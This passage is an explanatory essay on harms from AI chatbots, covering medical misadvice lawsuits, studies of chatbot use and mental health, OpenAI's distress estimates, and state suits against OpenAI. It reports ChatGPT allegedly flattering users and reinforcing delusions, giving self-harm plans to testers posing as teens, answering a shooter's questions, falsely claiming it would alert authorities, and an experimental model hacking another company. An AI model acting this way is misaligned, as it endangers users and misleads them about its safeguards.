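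Winters had seen doctors for years and says they largely dismissed his symptoms. In October 2024, he asked ChatGPT about a numb thigh, and it explained when to seek care and told him to consult a healthcare provider. His lawyers say ChatGPT gave such reminders less often as he used it more.

On June 8, 2025, he became so dizzy while preaching that he had to stop the service. Emergency workers examined him and said he appeared stable. After he got home, ChatGPT allegedly told him that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate heart rate and blood pressure, and that he was right to rest in his recliner. Two days later he was too dizzy to stand and sent a photograph from the floor. ChatGPT told him how to get back to the chair but did not tell him to seek help. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, it called his choice "incredibly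 brave".

Hours before the emergency on July 13, he mentioned tenderness in his groin. ChatGPT allegedly said this was "not something dangerous". A doctor would have asked about it more urgently, because pain in the groin or leg of someone who has hardly moved for weeks can be a sign of a clot in a deep vein, which may travel to the lungs.

One of his hospital doctors wrote, "I do not believe he has any dysautonomia", which is stronger evidence of a wrong diagnosis than anything in the chats. It is less clear how the advice caused the embolism. According to the complaint, his doctors concluded that the clots came from lack of movement, but also said that smaller embolisms might have caused his earlier symptoms. If clots were already causing the dizziness in early June, the advice to stay in the recliner did not start them, though it may have made them worse and delayed their discovery. The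 emergency workers also missed any clots present at the time, but they saw him only once, while he kept reporting to ChatGPT for another five weeks.

### Bromide in place of table salt

The third case comes from a medical journal. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who went to the hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history. After reading about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride), he had decided to remove chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT and then replaced the salt with sodium bromide for three months.

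Bromide was once a common sedative, but it builds up in the body and can cause confusion, paranoia and hallucinations. The man began hallucinating in the hospital, and doctors held him there against his will after he tried to leave. He recovered with treatment and went home after three weeks.

The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the man may have received a true statement about chemistry and applied it to food. The report is good evidence that bromide poisoned him, but it does not reliably show what ChatGPT advised.

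### Ordinary questions without a crisis

The deaths of Adam Raine and Stein-Erik Soelberg involved warning signs that an operator could try to detect, such as talk of suicide or belief in a conspiracy. A question about a tender groin or a salt substitute contains no such signs, so it would not trigger a crisis protocol, and a hotline number would not help. The operator needs a chatbot that gives correct medical information, asks for missing facts and recognizes when someone needs a doctor.

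A chatbot's medical advice can harm people who are not young, isolated or mentally ill. Wan was lonely, but Winters had a congregation and a wife who is a registered nurse, and the man with bromide poisoning became paranoid only after taking bromide. A single confident error can be enough to cause harm, even if the user has not spent months growing attached to the chatbot.

Long conversations and flattery can still make a medical error worse. ChatGPT had stored notes about Winters's religious beliefs in its memory, and it mixed scripture into its advice. Wan wanted to hear that she could manage without the drug, and ChatGPT often agreed. But legal arguments from the delusion cases do not fully apply to medical cases. According to Winters's complaint, consumers would not expect a chatbot to encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions", a phrase that describes Allan Brooks's experience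 much better than Winters's.

An operator could have the chatbot send everyone with a symptom to a doctor, but that would waste many people's time and teach users to ignore the advice. It would also lose real benefits. WBHM's *‘ChatGPT saved my life.’* reports that Bethany Crystal, a New York business owner, asked ChatGPT about red spots on her legs. She says it told her, "You need immediate evaluation for possible bleeding risk". She turned out to have a rare autoimmune disorder that can lower the number of platelets, the cells that help blood clot.

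The New York Times' *Doctors couldn't help them. They rolled the dice with AI* (2026) describes a woman named Gamwell who had chronic pain. She gave ChatGPT her symptoms in precise medical terms, asked for ten possible diagnoses and rejected the implausible ones. One of the remaining diagnoses, a vascular disease, proved correct, and after surgery she is free of symptoms. She doubts that many users could have sorted the suggestions as she did.

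### How well people judge symptoms with a chatbot

An experiment supports her doubt. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios from a set of ten that doctors had prepared. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, with options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally consult, such as a search engine.

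Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The conversations therefore did not give participants the full benefit of the models' medical knowledge. Participants often left out important details, and when a model listed several possibilities, they did not reliably pick the right one. Small changes in wording could also change the advice. When two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, a model advised one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

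These participants were imagining someone else's illness, and a person in pain might describe the symptoms more fully. All three models are also now old. A newer one that asks better questions could close much of the gap, but an operator would have to test it with people to find out. The chatbot users and the control group chose the right action about equally often, so the experiment provides no evidence that chatbots made decisions worse overall.

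Winters's lawyers cite a test of ChatGPT Health, a service that OpenAI launched in January 2026 "to support, not replace, medical care". According to Tech Justice Law's summary, researchers ran 60 written cases under 16 conditions and collected 960 responses. The service missed high-risk emergencies in more than half of the acute cases. The test involved no patients, so it measured the advice itself, unlike the study by Bean and colleagues, which measured what people did with chatbot advice.

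Evidence of benefit is stronger when a clinician uses the model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Some clinicians had a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients' own reports of recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI helped run the study. Unlike Wan, these clinicians could examine the patient and recognize bad advice.

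### Practicing medicine without a license

Winters accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license. So do Wan's parents, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, and a family whose case appears in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. Several states have also sued OpenAI partly over medical advice.

California forbids people without a physician's certificate from practicing medicine or claiming to do so. Winters bases a claim of negligence per se on this law, just as four of the bereaved families base theirs on the ban on aiding suicide. If he proves that OpenAI broke the law and that this caused his injury, OpenAI would have to show that it took due care. This would help Winters greatly, because there is little settled practice for judging whether a chatbot maker was careful. But the law firm McGuireWoods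 (2025) calls the theories in such cases "untested" in its discussion of an earlier suit that accuses ChatGPT of unlicensed psychotherapy.

Licensing law is written for human practitioners, who can train, pass an examination and lose the right to practice. A chatbot cannot apply for a physician's certificate, so treating its advice as medical practice would in effect ban that advice, however accurate it was. Crystal's chatbot also assessed one person's symptoms and told her what to do. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. California has chosen a narrower ban, on chatbots diagnosing children.

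Medical information is also hard to separate from medical practice. Describing a drug's side effects in a handbook for any reader is not practicing medicine, but applying that knowledge to one patient, as a doctor does, is. ChatGPT can do both in the same reply, and the alleged advice to Wan and Winters was clearly the kind a doctor gives a patient.

Even then, the missing license may not have caused the injury. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a patient suing an unlicensed chiropractor still had to prove a lack of proper skill or care. New York later changed this rule by statute, and California's courts need not follow it, but the reasoning applies well to a chatbot. If Winters's account is true, he was harmed because the advice was wrong, and a license would matter only as a sign of competence.

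His lawyers also cite a newer California law that bars AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed human professional. It took effect in January 2026, about six months after his embolism. In the passages in his complaint, ChatGPT sounds like a doctor but never claims to be one. The law would apply more clearly to the Character.AI character that claimed to be a licensed therapist.

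An exemption in California's licensing law may be a better model for regulating chatbots. It lets some unlicensed practitioners, such as alternative healers, offer treatment if they disclose that they have no license. They must not recommend stopping prescribed drugs, or diagnose and treat people in ways that risk serious harm. Winters's lawyers cite these conditions to argue that OpenAI does not qualify for the exemption. Lawmakers could adapt the rule about prescribed drugs to chatbots and have testers check compliance by posing as patients who want to stop taking a drug. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, since a severe allergic reaction can require a patient to stop a drug at once.

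## How many users are affected

The lawsuits and case reports describe dozens of people, while ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025. That month, OpenAI estimated how many of those users show signs of serious distress. The estimates are large, but they do not show how many people the product has harmed.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company estimated how often users' chats show signs of psychosis, suicidal intent or unhealthy attachment. The company first wrote detailed guides to what these signs look like in a chat, and outside clinicians reviewed its definitions.

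| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some users appear in more than one row, so the total is less than 3 million people. The weekly figures can't be converted into yearly ones without knowing how many users recur from week to week. The yearly total for suicide could range from 1.2 million, if the same people talked about it every week, to 62 million, if they were different people each week.

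OpenAI says its system has to accept some false alarms because a stricter one would miss too many dangerous conversations. These conversations are so rare that even a tiny error rate can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose 0.10% of users voice suicidal intent, and the system catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, two-fifths of them wrongly, and still miss 80,000 people who had voiced suicidal intent. OpenAI did not say how often its system misses cases or raises false alarms, and it warned that its estimates might "change materially".

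OpenAI is not known to have published newer percentages. In February 2026 it reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the percentage showing signs of suicidal planning had stayed the same, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, comes closer to measuring harm. It estimates that 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and that 0.048% showed evidence that such a distortion had occurred. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the first figure would mean about 76,000 conversations a day with that potential. The percentages are similar to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania, but they are shares of conversations, not people, and a user can come away with a false belief without being ill.

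### Why the figures do not measure harm

OpenAI's 0.15% includes suicidal users whether ChatGPT gave them dangerous advice, persuaded them to call a friend or made no difference. It also includes people who were suicidal long before they used ChatGPT. In US government surveys, about one in 20 adults reports seriously considering suicide in the past year, so even a harmless product with this many users would receive many messages about it. The three categories also leave out people like Scott Winters, who says ChatGPT harmed him when he asked about dizziness.

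The number of distressed users who received a bad reply would be more useful. OpenAI estimates that its October update led to 65% fewer replies that broke its rules on suicide and self-harm, but it does not give the rate before or after. A fall from 10% to 3.5% of distressed users would mean that 42,000 people a week still got such a reply, while a fall from 0.1% to 0.035% would mean that 420 did.

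In the company's own tests, the updated GPT-5 model followed the rules on suicide and self-harm 91% of the time, compared with 77% for its predecessor. But the company chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce failures, so the scores don't measure how often the models follow the rules in ordinary use.

### 72,000 deaths with no effect at all

The world suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide every year, or nearly 200 a day, even if the product had no effect on any of them. The true figure could be well above or below this, because the users' mix of ages and countries differs from the world's.

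Many of these people would have used ChatGPT in their last weeks because they used it every week, and some would have told it about their suicidal thoughts. Some families would therefore find such chats even if chatbots were harmless. The chatbot's replies are much better evidence against it than the fact that the conversation took place.

By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, 720 more people would die each year, far more than all the deaths in the lawsuits. The increase would not be visible in national statistics, because suicide rates often change by more than 1% from year to year for other reasons. A 1% reduction would save 720 people a year and be just as hard to see, and it would not appear in court records because prevented deaths don't lead to lawsuits.

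### The comparison that would show an effect

To detect an effect, researchers need two groups that differ only in the chatbot they used. Operators can easily create such groups because they already test changes on a small share of users. Suppose an operator gave a new safeguard to a random half of 200 million users for a year. At the world rate, about 9,000 people in each half would die by suicide. If the safeguard prevented 5% of those deaths, the half with the safeguard would have 450 fewer, more than three times the gap that chance typically produces. With only a million people in each half, the safeguard would prevent four or five of 90 deaths, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

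Withholding a promising safeguard from 100 million people for a year would be hard to defend. Releasing it in stages over several weeks would still let researchers compare people who have it with people who don't yet. They could count hospital treatment for self-harm, which is much more common than suicide.

The necessary data are split between organizations. An operator knows which version each user had and what the chats contained, but it usually does not learn who died. Death registries and hospitals record deaths and illnesses without access to what those people had typed. Somebody would have to link the two sets of records under strict privacy rules, and the annual reports that California requires of operators will not do this. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that would do so on a small scale, by comparing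 patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records.

Outside researchers could also study sudden changes in a product. When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, 17-year-olds lost access while 18-year-olds kept it. They could check whether emergency visits for self-harm then fell among 17-year-olds compared with 18-year-olds. However, most teenagers never used the app and some got around the ban, so a real effect might be too small to detect.

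### A randomized trial of loneliness and dependence

Experiments are more practical for milder outcomes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

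The differences between the groups were small. People assigned personal topics ended up about 0.03 points lonelier, on a scale from 1 to 4, than those who chose their own, but slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Both voices led to a little less loneliness and dependence than text did, and the engaging voice was no worse than the neutral one. This is some evidence against the idea that a more human-sounding chatbot always makes people more attached to it.

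The trial's best-known result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, socialized less and were more dependent on it. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but they did not randomly assign how much people used it. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone both lonelier and more likely to chat. Loneliness and socializing also fell slightly across the whole sample, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain these changes.

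These results are hard to apply to the people in the lawsuits. The participants were about 40 years old on average and used ChatGPT for just over five minutes a day. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, while Adam Raine, by his parents' account, spent nearly four hours a day on it.

### Psychiatric records in Denmark and Tennessee

Medical records show how often doctors notice a problem. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark, covering September 2022 to June 2025. Three researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. From these notes, they judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 patients. The most common problems were delusions (11 cases), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Another 32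 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

The 38 patients are about 0.07% of the total, but this is not an estimate of risk. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the search missed patients who never mentioned them. The notes also cannot show whether a patient would have become worse without using a chatbot. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that the study shows only "the tip of the iceberg". He may well be right, but these records cannot show how many cases the search missed.

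Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee began a similar search after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that 28 of 215,712 mental health patients, or 0.013%, had psychosis linked to chatbot use. The Danish delusion cases alone come to 0.02% of patients, so the two studies' results are closer than their headline figures.

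The Vanderbilt team also classified the chatbot's role in each case. It had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of cases and was the subject of the delusion in 21%. The chatbot rarely seemed to trigger new symptoms. Yet 61% of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Another possible reason is that first-episode patients tend to be younger and probably use chatbots more.

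Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers connect this with the model's sycophancy. The timing is weak evidence, because the number of ChatGPT users also grew rapidly in this period and doctors became more likely to ask about it. To attribute the increase to the model, researchers would need to compare cases per user before and after its release.

Some psychiatrists have seen no increase. John Torous, a Harvard specialist in psychosis, expected a wave of patients when he read the news reports, but "the wave never came", according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). This is compatible with the Vanderbilt results, because if a large medical center recorded 28 cases in more than three years, many psychiatrists would have seen none.

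### Teenagers who turn to chatbots for support

Surveys give some idea of how many young people are exposed. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites data from the research organization RAND showing that 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21, and 22% of those aged 18 to 21, use generative AI for mental health advice. Newsday reports that one-third of teenagers have used AI companions for social interaction, a broader category that can include joking with an invented character.

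Psychologist Mitch Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 middle school students in one US state and found that more than half used chatbots. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) relays the finding that two to four children in every classroom (8% to 16% of a class of 25) would rather interact with an AI than with another child. Many adults worry more about this preference than about a child occasionally asking a chatbot about stress. A survey taken once cannot show whether chatbots made these children withdraw or whether they were already lonely.

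Michigan Medicine points out that psychosis most often begins between 18 and 21, the same ages at which RAND found the higher rate of use. Many young people who use chatbots will therefore develop psychosis even if chatbots play no part in causing it.

### Evidence that chatbots can help

The best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots built for therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues tested Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College trained on therapy conversations written for the purpose. They recruited 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average, clearly more than among those on the waiting list.

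People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which tends to make any treatment look better by comparison. The researchers also monitored the conversations and could step in if someone was in danger. ChatGPT's users have no clinical team following their chats. The trial therefore shows that a chatbot can relieve depression under supervision, but not whether ordinary chatbots do. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* similarly contrasts supervised tools, which their makers label as an addition to professional care, with general chatbots. It also cites survey data suggesting that more Americans may get mental health support from ChatGPT than from any health care organization. At that scale, even a small average benefit would help many people.

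Evidence of benefit from general chatbots is thinner. Anthropic found that people who came to Claude for advice, counseling or company typically sounded more positive as the conversation went on. The study drew on a random sample of about 4.5 million chats from April 2025, according to its appendix. But mood within one chat is a poor measure of welfare, because people can sound happier during a harmful conversation, as Allan Brooks probably did while ChatGPT was praising his mathematics.

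### The Human Line Project's collection

The Human Line Project has gathered the best-known collection of cases. Etienne Brisson started it in March 2025 and looked for people's stories on Reddit, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. The collection grew from nearly 300 cases to 350 by March 2026, according to Futurism. Audience Intelligence, summarizing a BBC investigation, gives a later total of 414. The project's support group, which Brooks helped found, had about 200 members in January, according to Michigan Public (2026).

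This is good evidence that the problem extends beyond a few famous plaintiffs and beyond one company's chatbot. The BBC also described a man who armed himself and waited for attackers after a character on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, told him they were coming.

The collection cannot show how common such experiences are. People submit their own stories, so the total depends on how many have heard of the project and will rise with news coverage. People who are still deluded are unlikely to submit their stories, while families considering a lawsuit have a reason to. The project's work with lawyers who are suing AI companies is a reason to check the stories against complete logs, though it does not make them false. The project also supplied many of the logs for the study of 19 users' delusional spirals, so the study and the collection are not independent evidence.

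Drug regulators face the same difficulty with voluntary reports of side effects. They use the reports to decide what to investigate, and they pay most attention to effects that rarely occur without the drug. By that reasoning, 400 reports of depression among chatbot users would mean very little. Reports from unconnected users whose chatbots all claimed to have awakened are more informative, because the idea came from the chatbot and investigators can confirm that in the logs.

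### Cause in one person and in a population

A single case can be fairly strong evidence when doctors have ruled out the usual explanations. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT intensely while writing his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. The man had no history of drug use and no personal or family history of mental illness. Seven months after leaving the hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full time.

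The case makes it harder to argue that chatbots affect only people who are already ill. But a first manic episode can come without warning at that age, and early mania could have driven the heavy use. Other cases are less clear. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes the chatbot as one of several interacting factors and not the main cause.

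*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the medical literature, concludes that existing reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Its standard of proof is reasonable for science, but a civil jury applies a lower one and has to decide only whether the product more likely than not contributed to one person's injury. A complete chat log, medical records and testimony from relatives may be enough to show that it did.

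No known study has measured whether chatbots raise or lower the rate of suicide or psychosis across whole populations. The available evidence is consistent with a small net harm, a small net benefit or no overall change. Even a finding of no change would not show that the product is safe. If a chatbot prevented a thousand suicides a year and contributed to a thousand others, the total would stay the same, but its operator could still save lives by correcting the harmful replies.

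## The suits by Florida and eight other states

A state can sue OpenAI without first showing that ChatGPT raises the rate of suicide or psychosis. Every US state has a consumer protection law against deceiving the public, and its attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, can enforce it against a chatbot company just as against a car dealer. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14. California sued in November over deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). No court is known to have decided any of these cases.

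### From a letter to ten lawsuits

Before the states sued, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other AI companies in December 2025 to demand better quality control and other safeguards, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). They wanted outside experts to audit the models for sycophantic and delusional replies, and companies to notify users who had received them. Both demands would fit well in a binding standard, but a company could ignore the letter without breaking any law.

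Iowa was preparing for a possible suit. In *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026), a letter dated April 29, Iowa Attorney General Bird's office asked for permission to hire a private law firm to investigate OpenAI. It recommended a contingent fee, under which the firm is paid only if the state recovers money. This lets a small office take on a very rich company, but it gives the lawyers a reason to prefer a large payment to a well-designed safeguard.

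In June several states sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for information. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to respond "constructively". States can demand records before suing, which gives them an advantage over bereaved families, who usually have to file a suit first.

In July an experimental OpenAI model hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and in August Bird led 15 states in demanding an explanation, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The October suits therefore cover rogue AI agents as well as harm to ChatGPT's users. The eight states filed separately, but Bernard and Hendrix found that they share lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms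 Teens* (2026) notes that all except Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

### Proving a false promise

Florida's *Complaint* (2026) is 83 pages long and has ten counts. Its first numbered paragraph contains only the words "Not so" and a footnote to OpenAI's web page on parental controls. Four of the counts rest on the state's consumer protection law, the Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act.

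Under that law, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. Florida cites a LinkedIn post in which OpenAI wrote that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". The state would have to show that the post was likely to mislead a reasonable parent, and that parents stood to lose by believing it. It would not have to show that ChatGPT caused any particular teenager's death, so OpenAI could lose this claim even if it proved that Adam Raine had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT.

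A state can also use tests of the chatbot as evidence. Florida cites researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, who posed as teenagers. ChatGPT typically gave them a brief warning and then detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. Others can repeat such a test, and it doesn't require reconstructing a dead child's state of mind. But the group published its results in August 2025, before OpenAI introduced parental controls. To prove that a later advertisement was false, Florida needs tests of the version OpenAI offered at the time.

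The October suits have the same problem. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that all their allegations may predate ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026. The states doubt that the current version is any safer. They have some support from Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, which said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

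Suing over advertising largely avoids two possible defenses. The First Amendment, which Character Technologies invoked against Megan Garcia, does not protect misleading advertising, and Section 230 does not cover what a company writes about its own product. OpenAI can still raise both defenses against claims about what ChatGPT told its users. It can also argue that some of its statements were too vague to deceive anyone. Courts tend to excuse general boasts such as OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission", but "safe by default" is closer to a promise someone can check.

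Florida's claim of unfair practices is harder to prove because the state has to show that a practice substantially injures consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. Florida's examples include releasing ChatGPT without adequate safety testing and letting children use it without age checks or parental consent. The need to show injury partly brings back the question of causation, although the state can point to injury across the public instead of in one identified person.

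The test also requires a court to consider ChatGPT's benefits to people. Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Bird criticized Altman for saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. The remark was clumsy, but a court applying the unfairness test must make a similar comparison of harms and benefits.

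Florida overstates some of the research it cites on harm. It cites the British experiment on medical scenarios as evidence that AI misdiagnoses people as often as they misdiagnose themselves, although the models did much better when given the full scenarios. It also cites the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI in a passage on teenagers' dependence, although the participants were adults.

The fourth consumer protection count relies on a rule in the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act that requires websites to obtain a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT and that OpenAI never asks their parents for consent. But the rule applies to a general-purpose service only if the operator actually knows that it is collecting a child's data. Florida infers that knowledge from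 widespread news coverage, which suggests that OpenAI knows it has young users, but not that it knows which accounts are theirs.

Most of the remaining counts, including negligence and defective design, resemble the families' claims and do require Florida to prove that OpenAI's conduct caused harm.

### What the states want courts to order

Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) and Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) summarize the October demands, not all of which appear in every suit.

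| | Florida | The eight states that sued in October |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | An end to the alleged unfair practices, including children's access without age verification or parental consent | Changes to how ChatGPT operates and stronger protections for users |
| Personal data | For children under 13: notice to parents, verifiable consent, parental access, no unnecessary collection and secure storage | Deletion of user data |
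| Other orders | No misrepresentation of ChatGPT's risks, and warnings about them | Limits on self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values |
| Civil penalties | Up to $10,000 per willful violation | Up to $50,000 per violation |
| Other payments | Damages, including triple and punitive damages, and legal costs | Damages |

Florida's demands on children's data are precise because a federal rule already spells out what companies must do, but its demands on self-harm and violence are much vaguer. An order against offering ChatGPT "without adequate safety testing" would leave OpenAI to guess what testing is adequate. Florida does not ask for a crisis protocol, a maximum failure rate in long conversations or an independent audit, so a judge who wanted to require any of these would have to design it.

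The size of a fine would depend on what the court counted as one violation. The maximum in Florida would be $10,000 if the court counted a single advertisement, and $200 million if it counted 20,000 children under 13 separately. Florida's definition of a willful violation includes cases where a company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the state would not have to prove that the company did know.

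In response to the October suits, OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and "industry-leading" protections for different ages. It added that "no system can be perfect", which is true but does not answer the deception claim. That claim depends on whether OpenAI told parents about the flaws it knew of.

### The Florida State University shooting

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba and injured six other people at Florida State University. Florida identifies the gunman as Phoenix Ikner, a student, and quotes from his chats with ChatGPT. He allegedly asked how many victims a school shooting needed to attract national attention, when the student union was busiest, and how his handgun worked. ChatGPT allegedly answered each question. Less than a day before the attack, he also asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at the university.

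Florida alleges that ChatGPT also advised the man accused of killing two University of South Florida graduate students in 2026 on how to cover up the crime. OpenAI responded that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people in both cases to seek real-world support, and that it had cooperated with the police. In June the Florida Attorney General said that state prosecutors were conducting a criminal investigation after reading Ikner's chat logs.

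Some of Ikner's questions were harmless on their own. A student might want to avoid the crowds at the union, and a new gun owner needs to know how the gun works. But combined with his questions about mass shootings, these questions suggest a plan, so a safeguard would have to assess all the questions together. It will still be hard to prove that the answers made the attack possible, since he could have found much of the information elsewhere.

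Consumer protection law fits these cases poorly because no advertisement misled Morales or Chabba. Florida's negligence and public nuisance counts fit better. A public nuisance is conduct that harms the health or safety of a community, and a court can order whoever is responsible to stop it. States used this theory against opioid makers with mixed results. Oklahoma's highest court rejected it in 2021, holding that nuisance law does not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product.

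### When a company should warn the police

In February 2026, nine people died in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including the shooter, Jesse Van Rootselaar. OpenAI has acknowledged that it banned Van Rootselaar's account for violent content in June 2025. It considered telling the police but decided that the account did not show an imminent and credible risk to others. Van Rootselaar later opened a second account. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for reporting to police and said it would report such an account today. British Columbia sued the company in September 2026.

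OpenAI's original criteria had a plausible purpose. A low threshold for reporting users to police would produce many false alarms, including police visits to novelists and people who were only venting. A visit from armed officers can also go badly wrong when the person they visit is mentally ill. People in distress might stop confiding in a chatbot that could report them, including some it would have persuaded to get help.

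But imminence is a poor test for a company that may review an account only once. An attack eight months away is not imminent, but a report would give the police or the person's family far more time to prevent it. By banning the account, OpenAI lost its best view of what the user did next. If a reviewer finds a credible threat, the company should report it even if the threat has no date.

American courts have faced a similar question about therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim when they know, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger. It based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. OpenAI has no comparable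 relationship with most of its users, although it may have a fuller record of a dangerous user's thoughts than a therapist would.

Lawmakers could settle the question by statute. Federal law already requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they know about. Threats would be harder to define, because a paragraph about a shooting may be part of a novel, while an abuse image is illegal whatever the sender intended. A statute could require a trained person to review flagged threats by a deadline, specify what that person must report, and protect companies that report in good faith.

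A chatbot's statements about whether it will report users to the authorities also have to be true. Florida repeats an allegation from the suit over Joshua Enneking's death that ChatGPT told him it would alert the authorities if he gave specific, imminent plans for suicide, and then did not. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. If the allegation is accurate, ChatGPT described a safeguard that did not exist, and consumer protection law is well suited to addressing that kind of false claim.

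### One company at a time

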